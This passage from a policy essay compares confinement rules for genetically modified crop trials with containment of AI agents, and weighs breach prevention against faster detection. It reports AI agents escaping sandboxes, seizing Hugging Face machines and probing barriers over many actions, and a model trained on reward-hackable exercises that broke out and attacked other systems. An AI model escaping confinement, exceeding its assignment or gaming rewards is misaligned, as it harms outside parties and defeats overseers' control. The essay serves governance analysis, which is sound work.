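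The bigger weakness is that Article 60 covers so few agents. The Act does not class a coding agent or browser assistant as high-risk just because it could cause damage. It also exempts testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A hacking test on a simulated network would normally be exempt, even though the agent might escape. So Article 60 probably would not have applied to the tests behind the 2026 breaches, even if they had all taken place in the EU. It would more likely have applied to Luna, the agent that hired staff for a shop in San Francisco.

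### Preventing breaches or finding them sooner

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between making breaches rarer and detecting them faster. A simple formula can help compare the two:

Expected harm = runs × breach rate × (initial damage + daily damage × detection lag)

Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs and 5 lead to a breach, close to the rate in Anthropic's first review. Suppose also, using invented figures, that each breach does $50,000 of damage at once and another $2,000 for every day it goes unnoticed. A breach that goes unnoticed for 90 days then costs $50,000 + (90 × $2,000), or $230,000.

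| Change | Expected breaches | Cost per breach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $230,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Halve the breach rate | 2.5 | $230,000 | $575,000 |
| Cut the lag to one day | 5 | $52,000 | $260,000 |
| Do both | 2.5 | $52,000 | $130,000 |

Faster detection reduces the harm by 77 per cent in this example, compared with 50 per cent for halving the breach rate. But the result depends on how quickly the damage occurs. If each breach did $1 million of damage at once, cutting the detection lag to one day would reduce the harm by only about 15 per cent.

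The two options save the same amount when the initial damage equals 88 days of later damage, or $176,000 here. When the initial damage is smaller, faster detection saves more. That is likely the case when a stolen password lets an intruder keep reading customers' files. The other option would probably have saved more in OpenAI's breach, because OpenAI's agents gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours.

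The formula assumes that the damage stops when someone detects the breach. A run can continue after an alert, as it did at OpenAI in June, so a developer should measure the lag until someone stops the agent. Daily damage may also grow, as it can when an escaped plant sets seed.

### Where the comparison with crops breaks down

Wind may carry pollen across a gap, but an AI agent can search for a way out, learn from each failure and try again. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success before it turned to a real company. If each of 1,800 actions had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a barrier, the chance of at least one success would be about 83 per cent.

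A boundary that works for one model may fail with the next. The distance corn pollen travels changes little from year to year, so APHIS could still use a table of distances from 2013. AISI's policy on internet access, by contrast, went out of date as models improved. AI developers would need to review their boundaries with every major new model.

Agents also act too fast for the deadlines in a crop permit. A written report within 24 hours is quick for a field trial, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less time. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. That would be faster than waiting for a person, but a false alarm could interrupt useful work.

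Breaches by agents are also more likely to happen together. An average of five breaches per test could mean about five in every test, or 500 in one test out of 100 and none in the rest. The second pattern could overwhelm the people who have to respond, and a developer might see dozens of clean tests before the one with 500 breaches. One breach is therefore a reason to stop every run that uses the same model.

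Developers can build some confinement into both crops and agents, by making plants male-sterile and by training models to stay within their assignment. To test how training can undermine this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training exercises that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had already released, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports removing such exercises, but good behaviour in a simulation does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Male sterility is a more limited trait, and breeders can check it by looking for pollen.

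AI developers have one large advantage over seed companies because they can withdraw an agent running on their own computers. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Scotts could not do anything similar with its bentgrass. But withdrawing an agent does not recover the data it has stolen. Developers also lose the advantage if they publish a model for anyone to download, because they cannot recall the copies, just as a seed company cannot recall scattered seed.

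### Earlier comparisons with genetic engineering

Grotto's essay *Genetically Modified Organisms* presents engineered organisms as a precautionary tale for AI governance. In its opening, which could describe either technology, government and private investors pay for a generation of research, most scientists and policy elites consider the products safe, and some commentators warn of a planet-wide catastrophe. The parallel concerns public hopes and fears, so it does not show whether a rule about harvesters suits a computer network. It is relevant to the harm from a breach, though, because buyers' reactions to StarLink corn and LibertyLink rice did far more measurable damage than the plants themselves.

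*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found lessons in each but no complete match for AI. The section on genetic engineering covers laboratory research and human embryo editing, not crop trials.

Vermeer mainly cautions that governments find physical things easier to control than software or knowledge. Genetic engineers work with cells and patients, which existing laws cover. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software, but determined users obtained it anyway, and the rules left lasting security weaknesses. Vermeer therefore warns against relying on control over the distribution of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is a strong reason to doubt that rules for trial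 deployments could contain a model anyone can download, but a weaker objection to those rules when the model stays on the developer's computers.

Agreement among researchers also made early genetic engineering easier to govern. In the 1970s, scientists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could continue. Vermeer attributes this success partly to a small research community and a narrow set of technical questions. Agreement was weaker by 2018, when a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work but not stopped it.

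In 2024, Vermeer saw no comparable agreement on the risks of AI and thought a pause in research was unlikely to succeed without such agreement, but added that a serious incident could change this. Two years later, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development.
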